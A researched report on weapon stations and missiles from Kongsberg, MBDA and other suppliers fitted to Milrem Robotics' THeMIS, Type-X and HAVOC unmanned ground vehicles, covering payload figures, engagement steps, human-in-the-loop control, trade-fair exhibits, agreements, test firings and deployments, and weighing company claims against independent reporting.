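# Weapons from Kongsberg, MBDA and other suppliers on Milrem Robotics' THeMIS and Type-X ground robots

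## How a weapon is fitted to a Milrem vehicle

Milrem Robotics is an Estonian company that makes unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which a person drives remotely or which partly drive themselves. Kuldar Väärsi founded it in Tallinn in 2013. The company showed the first concept of its small tracked vehicle, the THeMIS, at the DSEI arms fair in London in 2015, according to its account in Joint Forces News' *DSEI 2019 ~ Fifth Generation THeMIS On Display* (2019). The much larger Type-X followed in 2020. EDGE Group, a defence group from the United Arab Emirates, took a majority stake in Milrem in early 2023. Sprenger's *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* (2023) reported that the deal had surprised officials in Brussels, who were examining its implications for joint European defence projects. By October 2026, the THeMIS was in use or part of a robotics programme in 20 countries,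 according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026), though some of those countries may well only be testing it.

Milrem builds the vehicle and other companies build the weapons. Milrem Robotics' *Robotics Solutions for Challenging Environments*, an undated brochure, offers the THeMIS with machine-gun mounts from five manufacturers, 20 mm and 30 mm cannon from three, and anti-tank weapons from several more, including the European missile maker MBDA. Milrem has little reason to develop its own weapons. It employed about 200 people when EDGE bought a majority stake, according to EDGE Group's *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics*, while the Norwegian firm Kongsberg has had its Protector weapon mount in full-rate production since 2001 and says it has delivered more than 25,000. An army that already uses a particular mount also has the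 spares and trained gunners for it, so a vehicle that accepts many makes is probably easier to sell than one tied to a single gun. Armed THeMIS vehicles are harder to study because no single company designs the whole system. The weapon's supplier, for instance, usually determines what the sights can do by themselves.

### The two vehicles

Milrem Robotics gives these figures:

| | THeMIS | Type-X |
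|---|---|---|
| Length, width, height | 2.4 × about 2 × 1.15 m | 6 × 2.9 × 2.2 m |
| Weight | 1,650 kg | 12,000 kg |
| Payload | 750 kg rated, 1,200 kg maximum | 4,100 kg maximum |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 80 km/h on roads, 50 km/h off them |
| Drive | Tracks, diesel-electric hybrid | Tracks, diesel-electric hybrid |

The THeMIS accompanies soldiers on foot and carries supplies, a stretcher, sensors or a weapon on the deck between its tracks. In both the THeMIS and the Type-X, a diesel engine turns a generator and electric motors turn the tracks, so the vehicle can move quietly on its battery with the engine off. A THeMIS runs for up to 15 hours on a full tank, but for at most an hour and a half on the battery alone.

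Milrem intends the Type-X to travel with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and carry a 30 mm to 50 mm automatic cannon. Unlike the basic THeMIS, it has armour. It has also remained a development vehicle for longer than the THeMIS. Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) reported that the large tracked UGV Väärsi was promising customers in June 2026 was the newer Vector, with a first batch due to reach the UAE in 2029–30.

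Sources give the maximum payload of the THeMIS as either 750 kg or 1,200 kg. Before September 2019 the vehicle could carry at most 750 kg, the figure Janes (2019) gave for the cargo version that spring. The fifth generation, launched that September, raised the maximum to 1,200 kg, according to Overt Defense's *DSEI 2019* (2019). Milrem still rates this newer vehicle at 750 kg, presumably for ordinary use, with 1,200 kg as the ceiling. EDGE Group, Milrem's parent company, mixes up the two figures in *THeMIS CASEVAC*, its product page for the casualty-evacuation version, which gives 750 kg as the maximum.

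### What a remote weapon station contains

A remote weapon station is a powered mount with cameras and a gun or missiles, which a person aims and fires from somewhere else. Armies first wanted these stations for crewed vehicles, so the gunner could stay inside behind armour. Putting one on a UGV increases the distance between gunner and gun from a metre or two to a kilometre or more.

EDGE Group's *THeMIS Combat with GUARDIAN 2.0 RWS* (2025) gives a fairly full parts list for one weapon station, made by the Spanish firm EM&E. Motors swing the gun through a full circle and tilt it from 20 degrees below the horizontal to 60 above. Gyroscopes sense the vehicle's pitching and rolling, and the motors cancel the movement to within 0.5 milliradians, or half a metre at one kilometre. A day camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder sit on a separate pan-and-tilt unit, so the operator can look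 around without moving the barrel. The rangefinder measures the distance to the target to within 5 metres. A ballistic calculator, the core of the fire-control computer, uses that distance to work out how far to raise the barrel to allow for the fall of the round. The operator can also set zones where the station will not fire, for example where friendly troops are standing.

The standard weapons on this model are a 12.7 mm machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher, which take their ammunition from a supply on the mount. Bigger turrets can have two feeds, like the 30 mm or 40 mm cannon on Kongsberg's *PROTECTOR MCT*, so the gunner can switch between types of round without unloading. Feeding is harder on a robot than on a crewed vehicle because nobody is inside to reload or clear a jam. When Milrem unveiled the Type-X, Väärsi complained in Shephard's *Milrem Robotics unveils Type-X RCV* that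 most turrets suit crews working under armour. He praised the new vehicle's Belgian turret because soldiers could reload and repair it from outside.

### Joining the station to the vehicle

Fitting a weapon station to a vehicle requires a mounting that holds the weapon steady, a power supply, a data link, and a console that gives the operator images and controls. The Protector on the THeMIS was an early case. Army Technology described it as a project of three companies, in which Milrem supplied the vehicle, Kongsberg the weapon station, and QinetiQ North America, a robotics and defence contractor, the vehicle's control system. Milrem Robotics' product page, *THeMIS Combat with PROTECTOR RWS*, dates the integration to 2017. It lists teleoperation, or control by a person over a radio link or cable, as the only method then working. It lists following a leader, driving between set points and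 moving as a swarm as still in development, but Milrem's later demonstrations have made that status out of date.

Suppliers can fit a weapon station to the fifth-generation THeMIS with less custom work than on earlier vehicles because it follows NATO standards for power and network connections. Milrem Robotics' page for the cargo version lists a NATO power socket, weatherproof network ports and an encrypted radio that can pass data from one unit to the next. The page gives a control range of up to 1.5 km in line of sight, while the brochure and EDGE's 2025 flyer both give up to 10 km. The difference may be due to the radio fitted. Control range matters for a teleoperated weapon because, without a relay, it limits how far the operator can be from the vehicle and still aim the gun.

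The console has changed most. In September 2025 Milrem launched ARCOS, a software suite that lets one operator monitor and manage several vehicles and their payloads, according to a company release in EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics Launches ARCOS-Next Gen Command Suite for Collaborative Robotic Operations* (2025). By June 2026 the company was presenting ARCOS as the link between weapon stations from Ukrainian, Australian and British makers, according to EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics demonstrates robotic C-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank Defence* (2026).

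### What the weights allow

Weight sets the first limit on what a vehicle can carry. The Protector weighs 172 kg without its gun and ammunition. Milrem's page lists a THeMIS fitted with the station at 2,130 kg, also without gun or ammunition, which is 480 kg more than the bare vehicle. Milrem does not explain the other 308 kg there, though a mounting frame and cabling would account for some of it. EDGE's flyer for the GUARDIAN lists a station weight of under 180 kg and a remaining payload of 570 kg, which together make up the vehicle's rated 750 kg.

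MBDA's IMPACT turret carries two MMP anti-tank missiles, the sights to aim them and a 7.62 mm machine gun. Widlund (2019) put the turret's weight at 250 kg, which leaves 500 kg of the rated payload, more than enough for the missiles and ammunition if the 250 kg excludes them. The turret is light because MBDA designed it for light armoured vehicles, as Defence Blog's *MBDA unveils the MMP missile integrated on four different combat platforms* explains.

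Kongsberg's RT40 is too heavy for a THeMIS. Stronell's *Kongsberg tests RT40 Protector weapon station on Type-X* gives its weight as 2,450 kg, which is twice the maximum payload of a THeMIS and 800 kg more than the vehicle itself weighs. A Type-X can carry the RT40 and another 1,650 kg.

MBDA's Brimstone, a longer-range anti-armour missile, falls in between. Overt Defense wrote that the six-missile launcher "adds 400 kg to the vehicle with each Brimstone weighing 50 kg". It is unclear from the article whether the 400 kg includes the six missiles, which together weigh 300 kg. If it does, the empty launcher weighs only 100 kg. If it does not, the full load is 700 kg, which is still within the rated 750 kg.

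A light vehicle has to absorb a gun's recoil as well as carry its weight. Both the THeMIS and the Type-X have appeared with 30 mm cannon, but such cannon can fire different ammunition. The EOS R400 station that Milrem showed on a THeMIS in 2026 fires 30×113 mm rounds, while Kongsberg's MCT turret fires 30×173 mm rounds. The second number is the length of the cartridge case. A longer case holds more propellant, so a 30 mm cannon does not necessarily give a THeMIS the firepower of an infantry fighting vehicle.

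### The steps of an engagement

Using the mounted weapon takes a series of steps. A person or a machine can do most of them, and the choice can differ from step to step.

1. **Detect.** Someone or something notices a possible target. This may be an operator watching a screen, but EDGE's flyer for the armed THeMIS also lists a radar that can track more than 300 objects at once.
2. **Identify.** The operator, or software, works out what the object is and whether it is a legitimate target. This is much harder than detection. The GUARDIAN's better thermal camera can detect an object 2.3 metres square at 17.3 km, but the operator can identify it only within 3.6 km.
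3. **Aim and track.** The station points the weapon and keeps it on a target that may be moving. Milrem's page for the Protector lists "Lock-on-Target" among its features, so the machine can take over at least part of this step.
4. **Authorise.** Someone with the authority to do so decides that the weapon should fire at this target.
5. **Fire.** The console sends the command and the weapon goes off.
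6. **Guide after launch.** This applies to missiles and not to bullets. Some need a person to keep steering them or to hold a laser spot on the target. Others find their own way.

The MMP illustrates the last step. Valpolini's *First firing of MMP from IMPACT Turret* describes a trial in France in which MBDA fired one of these missiles from an IMPACT turret on a four-wheeled vehicle. The system locked on to a target about 3,500 metres away, and the missile flew in "fire and forget" mode. In this mode the missile steers itself after launch, so the human decision comes before it leaves the tube.

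With MBDA's Brimstone missile, the person who identifies the target may be a long way from the person who launches. MBDA says observers elsewhere can supply the target's location, so the missile can attack something that can't be seen from the vehicle's position. The remote operator sends the targeting data over a military network, and the missile homes in by radar or on a laser spot, according to Defense Mirror's *MBDA's Brimstone Missile Equipped THeMIS UGV Debuts at DSEI 2019* (2019).

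Autonomous driving is separate from all this. Milrem sells it as the Milrem Intelligent Function Integration Kit (MIFIK), a package of software and sensors that it also offers for other firms' vehicles. Santos (2025), in *Milrem Robotics launches Havoc combat UGV*, listed the sensors as lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), day and night cameras and thermal imagers. A Milrem representative told her that AI enables the driving. MIFIK lets a vehicle follow a person or a convoy, drive a route between set points, avoid obstacles, patrol in a loop and return home. Valpolini (2021), in *Milrem Robotics demonstrates off-road autonomy*, described a trial in which one THeMIS followed an operator along an obstructed path and a second then followed the first. When the second drove home by itself, the operator stepped in front of it to trigger its obstacle detection.

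None of those functions selects targets. Driving and target selection can in principle be automated independently, so a vehicle that drives itself to a firing position can still need a person for every shot. However, Milrem Robotics has described automating detection, the first step of targeting. After demonstrating driving between set points at an Estonian firing range, the company described a patrol vehicle that would detect approaching people or vehicles by itself and alert a human operator, who would control the trigger. Its brochure also lists target detection among the autonomous functions of its command software.

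With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire at a target until a person authorises it. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can go through all the steps by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person is distracted or the radio link fails, a weapon with a human in the loop should not fire, but one with a human on the loop may, unless its designers have made it stop when it loses contact.

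Companies do not always use the words this way. According to Milrem's brochure, the Type-X navigates and performs tasks autonomously while "keeping the operator in the loop with real-time Situational Awareness". Here Milrem promises the operator a live picture of what the vehicle is doing, but not that the vehicle will wait for permission to fire.

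## Armed versions shown at trade fairs and announced in agreements

Most weapons for Milrem's vehicles were first shown publicly at an arms fair, usually Eurosatory in Paris, DSEI in London or IDEX in Abu Dhabi. A display is good evidence that two firms worked together and that some hardware existed, but it does not prove that the weapon could fire from the vehicle, that anyone bought it or that soldiers received it. A signed agreement is weaker evidence, because firms can sign one before they have built anything.

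The hardware on display is not always functional. Milrem's eight-wheeled HAVOC first appeared at IDEX in February 2025 as a full-size mock-up, according to Shephard's *IDEX 2025* (2025). For DSEI that September, the American firm Moog put its weapon mount on a THeMIS. ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Showcases Advanced THeMIS Combat UGV Solutions at DSEI 2025* (2025) says the mount carried "representative launchers" from Thales and others, which were probably dummies. Much of the trade press reprints company announcements of this kind. Most of the less flattering details come from Janes and Shephard reporters, who can question the exhibitors.

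### MBDA's missiles

MBDA and Milrem announced their first joint project at Eurosatory in June 2018. They planned to mount MBDA's IMPACT turret, with its MMP anti-tank missiles, on a THeMIS. Alar Laneman, a retired brigadier general who advised Milrem, said in the magazine Al Defaiya that enemy sensors can easily detect the body heat of soldiers waiting in a city with an anti-tank missile. A robot that gives off little heat could wait instead, so the soldiers could stay at a safe distance.

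The vehicle appeared at IDEX in February 2019, carrying two missiles and a machine gun. Milrem Robotics (2019) billed it as the world's first anti-tank UGV but in the same release called it an "advanced concept", and chief executive Kuldar Väärsi described it as still "under study". The French army had been receiving the missile since late 2017 and was already using it on operations, but this does not show that the robot was ready. Väärsi told Widlund that the two companies would keep testing together and eventually hoped to hold a live-firing trial, but he would not give dates.

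Neither company has since reported such a trial or an order. MBDA has fired the missile from the same turret, but mounted on a Sherpa, a four-wheeled armoured vehicle. MBDA announced the first of these shots, in France, in a January 2021 press release. Two more followed in Cyprus in September 2022, when a small drone picked out the target and passed it to the turret over a secure link, according to Joint Forces News (2022). UGVs with observation sensors or a medium turret also took part in the Cyprus event, according to MilitaryLeak (2022), which did not name their makers, but the Sherpa fired the missiles. MBDA now calls the MMP the Akeron MP, as Army Recognition noted, so later reports may not use the old name.

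MBDA's second project with Milrem became public in September 2019, seven months after the first vehicle, when MBDA showed a THeMIS with a launcher for six Brimstone missiles at DSEI. Hughes (2019), in *MBDA unveils surface-launched Brimstone platform concepts*, reported that MBDA had paid for the launcher from its own research budget, and illustrated the THeMIS version with a computer-generated image because the real one had yet to appear. At a Polish fair the same year, MBDA put twelve Brimstones on an old BWP-1 infantry fighting vehicle. The company was evidently looking for any ground vehicle that could carry a missile it had designed for aircraft, and the THeMIS was one candidate.

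MBDA pitched the THeMIS version to the British Army, which wanted new ways to stop massed armour, according to UK Defence Journal (2019). Brimstone can turn sharply after launch towards a target well off to one side, so the launcher only has to rise and does not need a rotating turret. That suits a vehicle as small as the THeMIS. MBDA described the integration in the future tense, saying it "will take advantage" of the missile's agility. Riho Terras, the retired general who then headed Milrem's defence division, cited the vehicle's service in Mali as proof of reliability, but it had not carried Brimstone there.

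No British order has been announced, and neither company has announced a Brimstone firing from a THeMIS. Both projects seem to have lapsed, although MBDA and Milrem have not said so. Milrem's undated brochure still offers MBDA weapons. But *How MILREM is Redefining Tactical Autonomy with Next-Gen UGVs*, a sponsored article that Milrem wrote for Calibre Defence after DSEI 2025, lists weapons for the THeMIS from Kongsberg, Thales, FN Herstal, Leonardo and EDGE, "among others", and does not mention MBDA.

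MBDA has moved on from the THeMIS to the larger Type-X. On 1 July 2025 Milrem announced that it had integrated and tested the Akeron LP, a missile with a range of more than 8 km when launched from the ground, on the Type-X, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Milrem Robotics successfully integrates Akeron LP missile system with Type-X combat vehicle* (2025). The turret also held a Cypriot direction finder for locating enemy radio transmitters. The work was part of MARSEUS, an MBDA-led project to hit targets that the launching vehicle cannot see. The European Defence Fund covered €25 million of the project's estimated €27.3 million cost.

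The meaning of "tested" is unclear. Army Recognition's *Europe arms Type X robotic vehicle with Akeron LP missile* (2025) reported that the system "was shown engaging targets beyond visual range" but did not describe the vehicle launching a missile. Defence Industry Europe's *MBDA* (2025) and West both reported that the long-range shots at the project's final demonstration in Belgium that September were simulated. A follow-on project, AktarEUs, runs until 2028. The missile is not exclusive to Milrem. Shephard's *Arquus and Milrem push their UGVs fitted with long-range missiles* reported that the French vehicle maker Arquus was preparing to demonstrate its own UGV, the Drailer, with the same missile.

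### Kongsberg and the Nordic Robotic Wingman

Kongsberg has worked with Milrem since at least 2017, when the two put a Protector on the THeMIS. In September 2021 they announced that they would together develop a combat vehicle, the Nordic Robotic Wingman. It was to combine the Type-X with a Kongsberg remote turret of the customer's choice. Kongsberg (2021) said its range ran from the RS2, a small weapon station, to the RT60, an infantry fighting vehicle turret that can also carry anti-tank missiles, and that all of them shared the same basic software. The two firms had the United States and Nordic and western European armies in mind. Defense News' *Milrem and Kongsberg are building a robotic wingman* (2021) described what they took to DSEI that month as a "concept".

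The following June, Kongsberg and Milrem fired Kongsberg's RT40 from a Type-X in Slovenia, then exhibited the combination at Eurosatory. ASDNews' *Kongsberg and Milrem Robotics Perform 1st Live Firing from the Type-X* (2022) called the firing a step towards the Wingman, which would accompany tanks such as the Leopard 2 and infantry fighting vehicles such as the CV90.

The Wingman seems to have faded away after that. The companies have announced neither a customer nor a cancellation, and they showed nothing under that name beyond a Type-X with a Kongsberg turret. The partnership continued, and Milrem kept developing the Type-X under other names. Its first customer was the United Arab Emirates rather than a Nordic country, and by 2025 a Kongsberg turret was on the HAVOC.

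Kongsberg also kept putting new weapon stations on the THeMIS. At Eurosatory 2022 it showed one with the RS6, which has a 30 mm cannon and a 7.62 mm machine gun, next to a French gunshot detector. Stronell (2022), in *Update*, asked whether the company intended to test this version. "We don't have a specific plan," a Kongsberg representative replied, adding that the choice of weapon station made no difference because the company had "a generic interface". If the interface is that general, putting a new Kongsberg station on a THeMIS takes little work and is weak evidence that any army has asked for it. Kongsberg had gone further with the smaller RS4, which it had fired from a THeMIS earlier that month.

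Both stations appeared again at Eurosatory in 2024. Milrem and its partners brought eight THeMIS vehicles, four of them armed, according to ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics' Combat UGVs Flood Eurosatory 2024* (2024). The vehicle with the RS4 now also carried a two-tube rocket launcher from Thales.

### The other suppliers

John Cockerill Defense, a Belgian firm, supplied the first turret for the Type-X, the CPWS II. The companies showed it to invited armed forces in June 2020 rather than at a fair, according to Joint Forces News' *Milrem Type-X RCV with Cockerill CPWS II Turret* (2020). Rovery's *Milrem Robotics unveils Type-X RCV with CPWS II turret* listed six 25 mm and 30 mm cannon the turret could take, one of them Russian. These were options, and most may never have been fitted to the vehicle.

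The table's two entries for 2021 are agreements to work together, which Overt Defense's *DSEI 2021* (2021) reported from London. The latest entry from outside Europe comes from ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Showcases THeMIS Combat-Cargo UGV at Defense & Security 2025* (2025), which covers a trade fair in Bangkok.

| Supplier and weapon | Vehicle | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cockerill CPWS II turret | Type-X | Private showing, June 2020 | Joint Forces News |
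| MSI weapon station, for guns up to 30 mm | THeMIS | DSEI 2021 (agreement) | Overt Defense |
| Hornet weapon station | THeMIS | DSEI 2021 (agreement) | Overt Defense |
| Leonardo HITROLE Light weapon station | THeMIS | Eurosatory 2024 | ASDNews |
| FN Herstal deFNder Light, for machine guns up to 7.62 mm | THeMIS, scout version | Eurosatory 2024 | ASDNews |
| Thales FZ602 rocket launcher | THeMIS | Eurosatory 2024 | ASDNews |
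| Saab short-range air-defence system | THeMIS | DSEI 2025 | ASDNews |
| Moog mount with representative launchers | THeMIS | DSEI 2025 | ASDNews |
| Valhalla LOKI, for guns from 5.56 to 12.7 mm | THeMIS | Bangkok, November 2025 | ASDNews |
| MSI TerraHawk weapon station | THeMIS | Eurosatory 2026 | Shephard |

The time from agreement to exhibit varies a lot. Milrem and Leonardo announced their project in October 2023 and displayed a vehicle eight months later. The British firm MSI agreed in 2021 to build a counter-drone vehicle with Milrem, and its TerraHawk was on a THeMIS at Eurosatory 2026. Milrem did not name Hornet's station among the weapons in its sponsored article, so that project may have gone no further than the agreement.

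The displays at these fairs can also mislead visitors about what customers take. Half of the THeMIS vehicles at Eurosatory 2024 carried weapons. But in *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector* (Kemp, 2026), a company official said that 90% of those going to Ukraine were basic versions for cargo and casualties, though the Ukrainians could modify them after delivery.

### Eurosatory 2026 and the new agreements

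By June 2026 Milrem was selling its armed vehicles mainly as a defence against drones. One THeMIS at Eurosatory carried the Slinger, a version of the R400 weapon station from the Australian firm EOS. Its 30 mm cannon can hit drones more than 1,000 metres away, according to a company release in EDR Magazine.

In February 2025, EOS and Milrem agreed to turn the R400 on the THeMIS into a finished product for a programme in the UAE, and possibly for Ukraine and NATO countries, as ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics and Electro Optic Systems Sign Agreement* (2025) reported. The technology firm MARSS showed the combination at DSEI that September, which a photograph in Milrem's sponsored article confirms. When EOS and Milrem signed a broader agreement in February 2026, an EOS spokesperson told Mandal, in *EOS, Milrem expand partnership on robotic combat solutions*, that they would "explore integration" of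 EOS weapons on Milrem's vehicles, starting with the THeMIS. The version shown at DSEI five months earlier was therefore probably some way short of being ready for sale.

The Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics brought a cheaper defence against drones, a remote mount with four shotguns for short-range use. It sat on a raised frame at the back of a THeMIS, leaving room for cargo underneath, while a second mount at the front held a 40 mm grenade launcher. A Milrem representative told Janes that the shotguns could help protect supply vehicles if the companies managed to integrate them. Frontline said that another firm, which it did not name, made the shotgun system itself, and that testing was still under way.

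Frontline's other exhibit, a twin version of its Buria grenade-launcher station, was more mature. Milrem had already reported firing a single Buria from a THeMIS in Ukraine (Barton, 2025, *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*). At the fair, the two companies signed a memorandum covering weapon stations, counter-drone vehicles and electronic warfare. Frontline hopes the agreement will open export markets, including the Middle East (Unmanned Airspace, 2026, *Ukrainian-Estonian team to create mobile robotic drone defence systems*).

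Milrem signed several other agreements around this time, and only some of them concern weapons:

- **EOS (February 2026): weapons.** The text that EOS published mentions counter-drone systems, missile and grenade launchers, large-calibre guns for heavy UGVs, and lasers. It says only that planned work "may include" them.
- **Frankenburg Technologies (June 2026): weapons.** This Estonian company makes the Mark I, a small guided missile for shooting down drones. Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics and Frankenburg Technologies Cooperate* (2026) reported that the two firms wanted to put it on Milrem's vehicles and hold a joint demonstration within about a year.
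- **Thales and EM&E: weapons.** A memorandum with EM&E and the Belgian arm of Thales covers a weapon station and 70 mm rockets on the THeMIS. The partners have the UAE in mind, according to GovConExec's *Thales, Milrem, EM&E Forge Robotics Alliance for UAE Defense*.
- **CNIM Systèmes Industriels (June 2026): not weapons.** The French company's agreement covers engineering reconnaissance, as Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics and CNIM Systèmes Industriels Sign MoU* (2026) reported.
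- **Hanwha and PGZ (2026): no weapon named.** Defence Industry Europe described the May agreement with Hanwha, a South Korean arms maker, as a partnership on a Romanian UGV programme. It described the March one with PGZ, Poland's state-owned arms group, as covering unmanned systems and industrial cooperation. Either could lead to armed vehicles later.

In another case of an exhibit coming before an agreement, Milrem showed the HAVOC with Frankenburg missiles at DSEI nine months before the two companies signed a memorandum on integrating the Mark I.

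### HAVOC and the fate of the Type-X

The HAVOC runs on wheels and is heavier and faster than the Type-X. Milrem gives its weight as 15 tonnes without payload and its road speed as 110 km/h. After the mock-up at IDEX, the company launched it in Europe at DSEI in September 2025. Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics Launches HAVOC RCV at DSEI UK* (2025) included Milrem's statement that the vehicle at DSEI had Kongsberg's medium-calibre turret with a 30 mm cannon. Santos, reporting from the same fair, wrote that it had a 12.7 mm gun. Army Recognition photographed the vehicle, and its *HAVOC Robotic Combat Vehicle Combines Firepower and Protection* (2025) supports Milrem's account, so the cannon is more likely.

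Nine months later, at Eurosatory 2026, the HAVOC carried a different turret, Moog's RIwP, which can combine a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, two kinds of missile canister, a radio jammer and a tethered drone, according to Army Recognition's *MOOG and Milrem Create Robotic Air Defense Shield* (2026). Milrem had launched the vehicle for reconnaissance and strike, but the two companies now presented it as mobile air defence. The HAVOC was the first Milrem vehicle to carry the RIwP.

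Milrem now shows the HAVOC instead of the Type-X as the large armed robot on its stands, but the HAVOC has not replaced the Type-X as a product. Shephard's *Milrem to unveil new 8x8 UGV as THeMIS backlog grows* reported that Milrem had improved the Type-X prototype and renamed it the Tracked Robotic Combat Vehicle. According to Kemp, the company's current tracked vehicle, the Vector, is also an improved Type-X. In a June 2026 release carried by Joint Forces News, Milrem said it was developing both the HAVOC and the Vector.

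The tracked vehicle also has a firm order, which is better evidence of demand than an exhibit. In January 2024 EDGE announced that the UAE's defence ministry had ordered 20 tracked combat vehicles with 30 mm cannon and 40 THeMIS vehicles, some of them armed. EDGE did not name the tracked model. Binnie (2024) thought it was probably the Type-X, and Defense Update (2024) identified it as the Type-X. A year later, ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Partners with SteerAI* (2025) listed the Vector as the combat vehicle in the UAE programme.

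The order is less impressive than it sounds because it is for a trial programme and the buyer is the home country of Milrem's majority owner. Defense Update expected a larger purchase to follow the trial. In September 2025, Väärsi said of the HAVOC only that Milrem was "talking to countries" that needed or were interested in a large UGV. According to Shephard's *DSEI 2025* (2025), Milrem had finished a prototype and expected to begin live-fire trials in the second half of 2026.

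## Live-fire tests, exercises and use in war

A live firing is better evidence than an exhibit because it tests whether the gun works, whether the operator's commands reach it, and whether the vehicle stays steady under the recoil. But the companies have published very little about the firings from Milrem's vehicles. Most announcements give only the date, the name of the weapon and an executive's assurance that the firing went well. Even the fuller accounts omit hit rates, stoppages and failures of the control link.

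### Test firings

The first armed THeMIS fired in November 2016. ST Kinetics, a Singaporean arms maker, supplied its ADDER weapon station, armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun, and the Estonian Defence Forces supervised the test. Väärsi, quoted by AI Online, said the aim was to check the vehicle's stability and its communication with the weapon station. He said "everything worked perfectly" and pointed to a video as proof. The announcement did not give the location, the number of rounds fired, or how far the gun was from the target and the operator.

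The announcement quoted praise from Riho Terras, who commanded the officers supervising the test and later joined Milrem. He thought the vehicle could "put Estonia on the map" as a source of military technology. The announcement did not include a verdict from the officers themselves, which could have been more independent.

The Type-X first fired on 8 June 2022, at the Poček training ground in Slovenia. Its RT40 turret held a 30 mm Bushmaster cannon with a linkless feed, which carries loose rounds to the gun rather than rounds linked in a belt. Stronell (2022) called this a live-fire demonstration, and it was closer to a sales event than to a trial. Kongsberg had invited customers and partners from 26 countries to a two-day meeting for users of its Protector weapon stations, with talks in Ljubljana on the first day and firing with a commentary on the second. With so many foreign guests watching,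 there is little doubt that the turret fired, but a company demonstrating to customers will naturally choose conditions in which its gun is likely to work.

Kongsberg's *Successful live fire demonstration in Slovenia* (2022) names the cannon and the type of round fired by the Pandur, a crewed armoured vehicle at the same event as the Type-X. For the Type-X it gives no rounds, ranges or results, and it is unclear whether the vehicle was moving. It also gives no count of stoppages, which would have been especially useful for a vehicle without a crew. Kongsberg also brought a THeMIS to Poček. It fired the smaller RS4 from a THeMIS that month, probably at Poček.

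Unusually, the Buria trials in Ukraine have a published range. On 12 August 2025 Milrem announced that the station, armed with a 40 mm Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher, had engaged targets precisely from a THeMIS at up to 1,100 metres. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Teams with Estonia's Milrem to Mount "Burya" Turret on THeMIS Drone* reports that Frontline put the range at more than 1,100 metres. Neither figure measures accuracy. The claim of precision is hard to interpret without knowing how many grenades were fired and how far from the target they landed, especially for a weapon that can do damage without a direct hit.

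It is also unclear how far the operator was from the gun. In a release carried by Aviation & Defence Universe, *Milrem Robotics and Frontline integrate THeMIS UGV and BURIA RWS*, Milrem said only that combining the vehicle and gun kept operators "safely out of harm's way". Barton reported that the Buria's own controls work over a cable from up to 100 metres away, close enough for one artillery barrage to hit both the operator and the gun. If Milrem instead sent the gun's video and commands over the vehicle's radio, the operator could have been more than a kilometre away.

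Milrem called the trial conditions "operationally relevant", according to Kemp (2025) in *Milrem THeMIS robot tests weapon firing to beyond one kilometre*. The phrase could cover anything from mud to radio jamming. The Buria can also receive target data from a drone or from Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat control system, but Milrem did not say whether the trials used either. Milrem planned more firing in the following weeks to test other battlefield scenarios.

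### Exercises with Estonian soldiers

Exercises are a better guide to how an army might use the vehicle, because soldiers rather than company engineers operate it. Estonia's Kuperjanov Infantry Battalion took an armed THeMIS into the NATO exercise Spring Storm, which ran from 29 April to 17 May, probably in 2019, when those dates fell on a Monday and a Friday. The vehicle carried FN Herstal's 12.7 mm deFNder weapon station and was used in attack and defence in countryside and towns, according to Rovery's *THeMIS UGV deployed in 'Spring Storm' with deFNder RWS*.

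The battles were simulated, and Rovery did not mention live ammunition, so the soldiers probably learned more about driving and positioning the vehicle than about shooting from it. Gert Hankewitz, Milrem's export director, said the exercise let the company assess, among other things, the "actual tactical communication range". Buyers would want to know this range, which is how far the radio works with trees, hills and buildings in the way, but Hankewitz did not give a figure.

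Estonia's Artillery Battalion used two THeMIS vehicles in a live-fire exercise in April 2021. One had a 7.62 mm machine gun on FN Herstal's lighter deFNder weapon station, and the other had a tethered surveillance drone. The armed vehicle went forward with an anti-tank team and a team of artillery observers, carrying the anti-tank weapons. It then gave covering fire while both teams fell back to the main position, where soldiers used the vehicle to evacuate casualties, according to ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics' THeMIS UGVs Used in a Live-fire Manned-unmanned Teaming Exercise*.

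Covering a retreat is hard for a remote gunner because friendly soldiers may cross the line of fire. The account omits how the gunner kept track of them, how close the bullets passed and how many hit their targets. Milrem's Jüri Pajuste called the event "an actual combat scenario", but it was an exercise. Lieutenant Mari-Li Kapp, who ran the battalion's operations and training section, thought UGVs could give direct fire support while other units withdrew. She thought they could also act as front guards by themselves, watching for the enemy and directing artillery. Her assessment is more useful than Pajuste's because she was not selling the vehicle, although it was published in a company release.

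### Unarmed service in Mali

The first THeMIS on a military operation was an unarmed cargo version. Estonian soldiers used it in Mali during the French-led Operation Barkhane, according to Army Recognition's *THeMIS UGV Unmanned Ground Vehicle used by Estonian soldiers deployed in Mali*. A Milrem release, published by Joint Forces News as *THeMIS UGV Completes First Mali Deployment* (2020), dates the deployment from April 2019 to April 2020 and describes patrols and supply runs inside the base. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles on Operation Barkhane in Mali*, the Estonian army's account by Karotamm, dates the start of testing to May 2019. Lieutenant Taavi Eesalu, a platoon commander who used the vehicle there, thought the extra capability could be critical in some situations.

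Janes' *Milrem showcases updated THeMIS UGV* (2020) reported that the THeMIS covered more than 1,000 km over sand and rock in temperatures above 50°C. This is good evidence about the engine and tracks, but it doesn't show whether a gun mounted on the vehicle would fire accurately.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has used the THeMIS since 2022, at first to carry cargo and wounded soldiers and to clear routes of mines. Milrem revealed the first armed version for Ukraine at a conference in Farnborough, England, in January 2025. Paul Clayton, the company's director of industrial partnerships, expected tests with a grenade launcher to finish that February after trials in Estonia, according to *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine* (Santos, 2025). In August, the company was still planning further live-fire tests.

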